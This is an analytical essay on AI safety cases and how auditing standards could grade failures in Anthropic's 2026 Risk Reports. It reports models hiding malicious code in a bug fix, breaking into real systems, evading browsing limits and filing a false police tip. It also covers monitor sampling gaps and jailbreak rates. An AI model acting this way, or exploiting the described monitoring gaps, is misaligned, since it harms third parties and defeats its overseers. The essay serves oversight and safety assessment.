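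The safety case covers only the public chatbot with its filter switched on, and it lapses if anyone finds a universal jailbreak. Connecting the same model to automated laboratory equipment would require a new case, because the equipment might do the steps that beginners find hard.

The assumptions are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, criticise an AI safety case that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but gives no argument connecting the two. In the jailbreak example, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence about whether terrorists could find one unless someone explains why the testers are a fair substitute for them.

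Now suppose a biologist shows that a beginner could get through the hardest step using only answers about vaccine production, which the filter allows by design. The filter is following the developer's rules, so a tester who checked a million answers against those rules would count no errors and could use the rule of three to put the error rate below about three in a million. But the first sub-claim is false, so the argument no longer supports the top claim.

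The top claim might still be true, perhaps because the attacker would fail at a later step, but the developer no longer has a good reason to believe it and should repair the argument before relying on it. A counterexample has no size, so it can't be added to a total like another $60,000 error in an audit.

Some claims can survive a counterexample. A filter can miss one request and still block "nearly all" of them. But a single unprotected route refutes the claim that nobody can reach the model without the filter, and Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic would have been such a route. Weakening a safety case's claims makes it harder to refute, but weaker claims also support less. If the first sub-claim said only that *most* attackers need blocked help, the biologist's discovery would not contradict it, but the top claim would no longer follow, since one attacker may be enough to cause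 a catastrophe.

### Doubt about the argument itself

An argument that nobody has refuted may still be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) is about this problem in estimates of very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. If a physicist calculates that the chance of such a disaster is one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the calculated risk, because scientists make serious mistakes in far more than one argument in a billion.

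If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the argument produces. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Each is weighted by the probability that its condition holds.

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then 0.99 × 1 in a million, or about one in a million, plus 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or ten in a million. That comes to about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

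| Change to the example | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| The argument yields one in a billion instead of one in a million | 10 |
| The chance of a flaw falls from 1% to 0.5% | 6 |
| The risk if the argument is flawed falls to one in 10,000 | 2 |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller barely changes the total risk. The developer would do better to look for flaws in the argument or add a safeguard that would still work if the argument were wrong.

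In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would add almost nothing to the explosion. Doing the same calculation more precisely would not have revealed the mistake.

Auditors can mostly ignore the chance that their method is flawed, because they accept much larger risks than a safety case for a catastrophic failure can. If a sound test has a 5% chance of missing a material error and a flawed one has a 50% chance, then a 1% chance that the test is flawed raises the total risk only to about 5.5%. The chance of a flawed method makes up most of the total risk only when the calculated risk is tiny, as it has to be when a failure would be catastrophic.

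The obvious objection is that the extra numbers are guesses. One could estimate the chance of a flaw from how often reviewers have found serious mistakes in similar arguments, but AI safety cases are too new to have much of a record. For the risk if the argument is flawed, one would use people's estimate without the argument, and someone who wanted to block a project could pick a frightening figure. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion.

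But a person who takes "one in a million" at face value is also guessing, because they assume the second half of the formula is close to zero. In the example below, if the risk given a flawed argument stayed the same, the chance of a flaw would have to be no more than about 0.1% to keep the total risk at two in a million. That much confidence would be hard to justify for a new kind of argument about a new technology.

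### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, contains one of the most detailed public arguments about a current AI risk. The risk is misalignment, which Anthropic defines roughly as a model's output being influenced by reasoning that a fully informed and reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

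A model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this might happen, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping onto outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments. It assesses the models it had on July 15, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model called "Model 2" that it uses only internally.

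Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It divides most of this total into three kinds of misalignment and, for each, multiplies three factors:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Known misalignment is misalignment that staff already have reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers should find it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough that testers could miss them.

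| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist; no separate rating for the harm | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Two further claims cover what this leaves out: that the eight pathways are sufficient, and that the risk of somebody misaligning a model on purpose is low.

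Most of the argument depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Finding no misalignment is good evidence that there is none if a model can't hide it, but very weak evidence if it can. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

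Suppose, with invented numbers, that if models can't hide, the chance of pervasive misalignment is one in 1,000 and safeguards would miss a tenth of the harm, for a product of one in 10,000. If models can hide, suppose the chance of misalignment is 5% and safeguards would miss 90% of the harm, for a product of 4.5%. Even if the claim that models can't hide has only a 2% chance of being wrong, the formula for doubt gives an overall figure of about one in 1,000, ten times the original estimate. Being wrong about hiding raises both the chance of misalignment and the share of harm that safeguards miss, much as a common-cause failure defeats several safeguards at once.

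Anthropic also argues that a model would need many attempts to do serious harm, and that its staff would catch at least one. Whether they would depends on where the attempts happen. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, a monitor checks 25% of the potentially impactful actions taken through the company's most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If the sampling is random, the monitor has a 95% chance of checking at least one attempt after 11 attempts at the higher rate, or about 1,500 at the lower rate.

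Monitoring can also record an attempt but fail to flag it. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the filtering stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real alarms. Anthropic adds that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some gaps in monitoring.

### From "very low" to "low"

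*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February gave Claude Opus 4.6 a similar rating. In August, the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change.

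Anthropic found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. It began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. Staff came across the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

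The final scan is reassuring about how common such incidents were, but the January incident took seven months to find, which is evidence against the claim that staff would notice misbehaviour in time. Claude's role in the scan also makes the result less independent than it looks, since part of the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

These incidents weaken one step in Anthropic's argument, but they don't refute its conclusion, because none of them was a catastrophe. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it noted a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task among the causes of the summer's incidents, along with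 motivated reasoning and poor operational security. In one case, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated.

Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test when it set the August rating. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. In Ord and colleagues' terms, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk if the argument is sound, but raised the overall rating to account for the chance that the argument is wrong.

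That is the right direction, but Anthropic gave no figure for the chance of a flaw or for the risk if there is one, so nobody can tell whether one step up the scale is enough. In the first example, allowing for a possible flaw multiplies the estimated risk by 11. If the chance of a flaw were 10%, the estimated risk would be multiplied by about 100.

Mowshowitz also points out that the overall risk can't be "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate misalignment alone as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would call the overall risk at least low and perhaps medium, while conceding that the labels have no strict definitions.

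In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer Risk Report by early December.

### A sum without numbers

Anthropic defines risk as total expected harm, which reintroduces the kind of sum that causes trouble with catastrophes. A more basic problem is that it may be impossible to estimate the terms of this sum.

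Anthropic can estimate known misalignment by projecting from a sample, as auditors do, because researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves under given conditions. AISI's count of nine runs out of 43 is one such measurement, though a rate from a hacking exercise without safeguards doesn't carry over to office work. With unknown misalignment, there are no errors to project from, so the estimate has to come from beliefs about what testers would have noticed.

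The harm has no clear unit either. In February, Anthropic expressed it as a ratio rather than an amount, reasoning that if its models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophic risks it was comparing them with.

Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely" to be prevented to mean 80%, which leaves a 0.02% risk. Another might choose 5% and 55%, which leaves a 2.25% risk. Both readers accept every claim Anthropic makes about pervasive misalignment, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

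Mowshowitz calls the breakdown an "accounting identity", true by definition but not obviously useful unless someone can measure the parts. This is a little harsh, because sorting every case into one of three kinds makes it harder to overlook one and lets critics say which part they reject. Mowshowitz does the latter with pervasive misalignment, arguing that if it existed and nobody knew, detection would already have failed, so there would be little reason to expect safeguards that depend on detection to prevent the harm. The factors therefore have to be conditional on each other, just as the miss rate of a second filter has to be measured on what the first one missed.

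Mowshowitz also questions the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it, and that context could cover much of its real work.

People who think about these risks disagree about how much the rare cases matter. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani argues that misaligned AI would have more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe even if every model did roughly what people intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from models with consistently bad goals, though rare bad goals could make that outcome more likely. If Subramani is right, Anthropic's third term could outweigh the other two, and testing provides the least evidence about it.

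### Safety engineers' objections

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for release, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The engineers say aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their design, rather than because test flights ended without a crash.

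For a weapons case, this would mean starting before training, for example by deciding whether to leave out some biological data. The developer in the earlier example started with a finished model that could already help make a weapon, so every sub-claim is about keeping attackers from getting that help.

Anthropic's August argument partly meets this objection. It covers internal use as well as release, includes problems that arose during training, and is part of a series. Anthropic also reviewed Model 2 before using it internally, and first used it in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz notes that this review was much shorter than the full one and that its evidence came mostly or entirely from older versions of the model.

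Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They connect this to a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start.

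They reject a different complaint, made by Bowen and colleagues, that a developer can stop testing once it has a single compelling safety case. They point out that military equipment needs reassessment until it leaves service. They are right about good practice, but a developer facing a release date could still write one safety case and use it to justify ending tests, as Bowen and colleagues fear.

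### Unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that none stated how much residual risk was acceptable or planned to estimate any probabilities. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and described safeguards against those. The essay argues that mature industries instead assume they have "probably missed something important" and allow for it.

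One of its examples is an Anthropic policy that promised a compelling case that no threat outside the company's evaluations posed a substantial risk. The policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues think Anthropic could justify leaving it out by showing that the risk from persuasion is below some percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand persuasive AI well enough.

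The August argument addresses some of this. Anthropic acknowledges limitations in the argument, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also openly defends its list of eight pathways as complete. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, because he thinks planning for eight dangers shows little about how a company would handle one it had not foreseen.

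Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical estimates for every source of risk, including unknown ones, and the total risk at which the companies believe going ahead is justified. Anthropic has combined the risks into an overall judgment without publishing numbers. It could fairly object that any figures would be guesses, and that a precise-looking guess can mislead people more than the word "low".

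A wide range would avoid most of that problem. If Anthropic thought the yearly risk was between one in 100 and one in 100,000, publishing that range would tell readers how little the company knew and whether it uses "low" for a risk of one in 100, though it would not settle whether to release a model. Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any numbers that companies publish, and consider that a large part of the reason to publish them.

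### Arguments that people can attack

The best defence of safety cases is that they give critics specific claims to attack, even when they contain no numbers. A company that announces only that its tests found no serious problems gives critics little to examine. Mowshowitz had expected stronger reasons in Anthropic's argument and finished it slightly less confident that the risk was low, but was glad that the company had disclosed so much. The same document includes a review by Claude, which raised the concern that Anthropic's training might make the company's alignment tests less reliable.

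The value of a challenge to a safety case depends on what the challenger can see. A reader of the public version can test whether one claim follows from another, but usually can't check the evidence. Anthropic left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of its public version, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This is sensible, but it hides the places where a reader would be most likely to find a counterexample.

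Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but did not use it, and it requested no redactions. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They could examine the reasoning more fully than the public, but they had to take much of the evidence on trust.

METR had far more access for its next review, which covered the section on automated research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact it, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic had also concluded that those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they already had. METR could accept the risk rating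 and dispute a step in the reasoning because Anthropic had stated them separately.

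## Judging a safeguard failure that caused no known harm

Outside reviewers like METR sometimes have to judge a safeguard that stopped working for months without any apparent harm. The company can argue, perhaps correctly, that nothing bad happened. Financial auditors hear the same defence when they find a broken control but no errors in the accounts, and American auditors are not allowed to accept it.

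### Broken controls behind accurate accounts

Auditors of many American listed companies give an opinion on the company's financial controls as well as its accounts. Under the PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2201*, controls are not effective if they have a material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. A reasonable possibility is anything more than a remote chance, and auditors can judge it without quantifying it. A deficiency's severity does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, so a company with accurate accounts can still have a material weakness.

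Suppose the company with a $20 million profit, where materiality is $1 million, uses software to match every supplier's invoice to a delivery. Someone switches the check off by mistake, and over eleven months the company records $30 million of unmatched invoices. The auditor examines them and finds no errors, so the running total of misstatements is zero. But $1 million of fake invoices could easily have gone unnoticed among the $30 million, so the auditor may still report a material weakness.

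Before deciding, the auditor looks for a compensating control, another control that would catch the same error. The PCAOB requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. A weekly glance at 20 invoices would probably not qualify, but a careful monthly comparison with suppliers' statements might. Auditors also consider deficiencies together, because several that affect the same account can amount to a material weakness even if none does alone.

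This approach suits catastrophic AI failures better than adding up errors does. The auditor can judge a safeguard before any catastrophe happens, and doesn't need a common unit for measuring different harms. A developer also can't earn a better grade by failing to look for damage. If only known harm counted, a developer that never searched its logs could report no harm.

Compensating controls apply less well to AI safeguards. Guidance from the North Carolina State Treasurer describes a company that protects its inventory with security devices and also counts it regularly. The count can keep the accounts accurate by revealing what is missing, which is enough for an auditor of those accounts even though it doesn't stop theft. But if a model without a filter helps someone make a weapon, detecting this later can compensate for the missing filter only if someone can still intervene before the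 attack.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a long failure of this kind. The company first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted the people with access, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers.

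A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody had a record of what the filters would have caught. Constantin does not report how Anthropic first noticed the problem. An outside tip in April concerned a separate failure, in which contractors exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain a key to the company's models. For about two weeks, that key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, also without biological filters.

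Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent on the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source of flagged conversations | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately seek dangerous answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

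Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

This evidence is useful but leaves doubt about the red-teaming conversations. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged ones and none was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. An attacker might well have been in this group. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, so a real attacker's requests would not have stood out.

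Anthropic's reassurance also rests partly on the conversations being short, since getting serious help with a weapon would probably take weeks of repeated use. But the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, roughly three times as many as participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had with their AI models. Most of the contractors' exchanges were presumably ordinary work, but someone could have spread a weapons project across many short conversations, and a reviewer who read them one at a time might miss it.

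An auditor would grade the failure by asking what else could have stopped an attacker. The main remaining safeguard was the models' training to refuse dangerous requests, which was a poor substitute for the filters. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without filters, compared with 4.4% with them. The vendors' screening added little protection, and nobody was watching for flagged requests.

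The best argument for a milder grade is that very few people want to build a biological weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one contractor in a million would have tried, with a 1% chance of causing an epidemic with the models' help. Among 50,000 contractors, the chance of an epidemic would be about one in 2,000. An auditor could reasonably call a one-in-2,000 chance of a misstatement remote and find no material weakness. But for an epidemic, that chance is 500 times the most lenient yearly limit that Koessler and colleagues found for an accident with 1,000 deaths.

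As the worst plausible harm grows, a lower probability therefore has to count as a "reasonable possibility". The PCAOB offers some support by asking auditors what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A prudent official might ignore a one-in-2,000 chance of a bookkeeping error, but not the same chance of an epidemic. By that standard the missing filters were a material weakness, even if Anthropic is right that nobody exploited the gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's account, similarly concludes that this was "not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

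An auditor following AS 2201 literally might still have given Anthropic a clean opinion in July, because the opinion covers controls on a single date, normally the end of the financial year. A repaired control can count as effective if it has worked for long enough since the repair. This makes sense for accounts that the company can correct. But a contractor who obtained dangerous instructions in December would still have had them after Anthropic restored the filters in April. An AI auditor should therefore grade the whole period, as well as the safeguards in place at its end.

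In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the feedback platforms. Because of the discovery, it retroactively raised that rating to "low" in August, separately from its change to the misalignment rating. This revision resembles a company's restatement of its accounts to correct a material misstatement, which the PCAOB treats as an indicator of a material weakness. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other similar problems it didn't know about.

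### A false tip to the police

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories of more visible failures. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own browsing tool. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact, so the list was provisional.

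In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general.

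Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it nine days later, on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

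Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught these actions. This broad response to cases with little known impact was sensible because the same weakness in monitoring could affect many tests.

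The spam filter should count for little as a compensating control. It stopped the tip from reaching investigators, but Anthropic did not control it, and there is no reason to think it would reliably catch invented witness statements. The worst plausible result of the tip was that detectives would waste time or suspect an innocent person, which would be serious for that person but not a catastrophe. Running commands on someone else's server could do more damage, depending on what the server controls. The exposure is hard to judge, since a model working on random webpages could come across almost any public form.

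On these facts, the failure resembles what auditors call a significant deficiency, which is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. That grade would be too mild if Anthropic had relied on the same monitoring for a model that could break into well-protected systems, because a 72-day delay would leave ample time for irreversible damage. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider a deficiency's possible future consequences, and here those depend largely on which model Anthropic runs next.

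Safeguards that Anthropic added after the break-ins discovered earlier in the summer might not have prevented the false tip. Anthropic built a filter that blocks a model when it aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. But Haiku was supposed to be using the internet, so submitting a form might not have triggered the filter.

Outside critics had already questioned whether Anthropic would notice such failures. Mowshowitz raised this concern about the summer's break-ins. Before a fourth incident came to light, a letter from US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three it had disclosed were the only ones.

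The false tip looks worse if we rank the two cases by their known effects, because it put a false statement into police records, while the missing filters left no sign of harm. But when we consider what could have happened, the missing filters look worse.

### Severity and confidence in an auditor's report

An auditor's report on either case should grade the severity of the weakness and the auditor's confidence in the facts separately. For the missing filters, an auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could be very confident that the filters were off, but much less confident that nobody had misused the platforms.

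Missing records can limit confidence that a safeguard failure caused no harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to the report, this agent and others had been working unmonitored, and staff learned of the problem only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. If the same agents had copied sensitive data without deleting anything, an auditor might have found no sign of harm and no way to look for it.

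In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for the second grade, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely substantially on what the company tells them. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

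A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusions, not a safer company. An AAL-4 audit could show beyond serious doubt that a developer's filters were useless, and an AAL-1 audit might find nothing wrong at a dangerous company. The levels are roughly the AI equivalent of "reasonable assurance" in financial auditing, but they include no equivalent of materiality because they don't specify how much harm, or what chance of it, is acceptable.

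In Anthropic's policy, the word "materiality" concerns missing information. Under the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers whether any redactions in a public Risk Report are material to their substantive disagreements with it. If a reviewer thinks the company has underestimated a risk because of a gap in monitoring, redacting that gap from the public version would be material. Redacting the name of an uninvolved supplier probably would not be.

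This wording is close to the original meaning in auditing, because it depends on whether the information could change a reader's judgment. But it only works if the reviewer disagrees with something. If a reviewer accepts all of Anthropic's conclusions, no redaction can be material, even one that would have led other experts to object. A broader test elsewhere in the policy avoids this problem. It treats a report as "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree.

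Reviewers need to see the missing passages to apply either test. The reviewers for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In August, Anthropic redacted the whole account of one incident. Claude, which reviewed the document, considered that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and, according to Constantin, argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

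### Whether to report every failure

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover "noteworthy" changes in its safeguards and departures from those it previously described, but the company decides what is noteworthy. A stricter rule would require developers to report every failure of a critical safeguard, even if it caused no harm. The case for this rule is strongest when nobody knows how serious a failure was, since the company may be wrong to dismiss it. Other developers can also learn from failures that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic says it disclosed its own partly so that others would check for the same gaps.

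One objection is that trivial reports would bury the serious ones. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems alone sends researchers about 50 cases a week to review, or around 2,600 a year. If the company published all of them, few people would read far enough to find the important ones. Companies might also stop looking for minor problems if each discovery led to a public report.

Auditors deal with this by deciding who receives each finding according to its severity. The table shows the PCAOB's approach and how an AI auditor might adapt it.

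| Grade | Who hears about it in a financial audit | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Management, in writing; the audit committee learns that management has been told | Staff responsible for the safeguard |
| Significant deficiency | Also the audit committee, in writing | The board and an outside safety body |
| Material weakness | Management and the audit committee, in writing; the published opinion cannot call the controls effective | The board, the regulator and, once disclosure is safe, the public |

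The PCAOB does not require auditors to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, but it also forbids them to report that they found none. This prevents readers from taking a limited search as evidence that everything else works. Similarly, an auditor who examined only an AI developer's most important filters should avoid implying that the developer's other safeguards were sound.

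Critical safeguards need an exception to this grading, because a developer could wrongly classify a dangerous failure as minor and keep it from outsiders. The developer and an outside body could agree in advance on a short list of critical safeguards. The developer would report every failure of a listed safeguard to the outside body, even one it considered harmless. Each report could be brief, stating when the safeguard failed, how much traffic was exposed, how staff discovered the failure, and what else could have stopped an attacker. The outside body could decide which failures needed a full investigation.

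The list of failures should distinguish a safeguard that is not working from one that makes an expected error. If a filter normally misses 1% of dangerous requests, one more miss is not necessarily a new failure. Leaving the filter off an entire platform is a failure even if nobody there asks a dangerous question. A miss that reveals a reusable way past the filter also belongs on the list, because the old miss rate may no longer hold.

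Anthropic could have found the missing filters sooner by sending a harmless test phrase, which the filters were set to block, through every platform each day. On the feedback platforms, the phrase would have gone unblocked on the first day. A reporting rule would not have revealed the missing filters before someone at the company noticed them.
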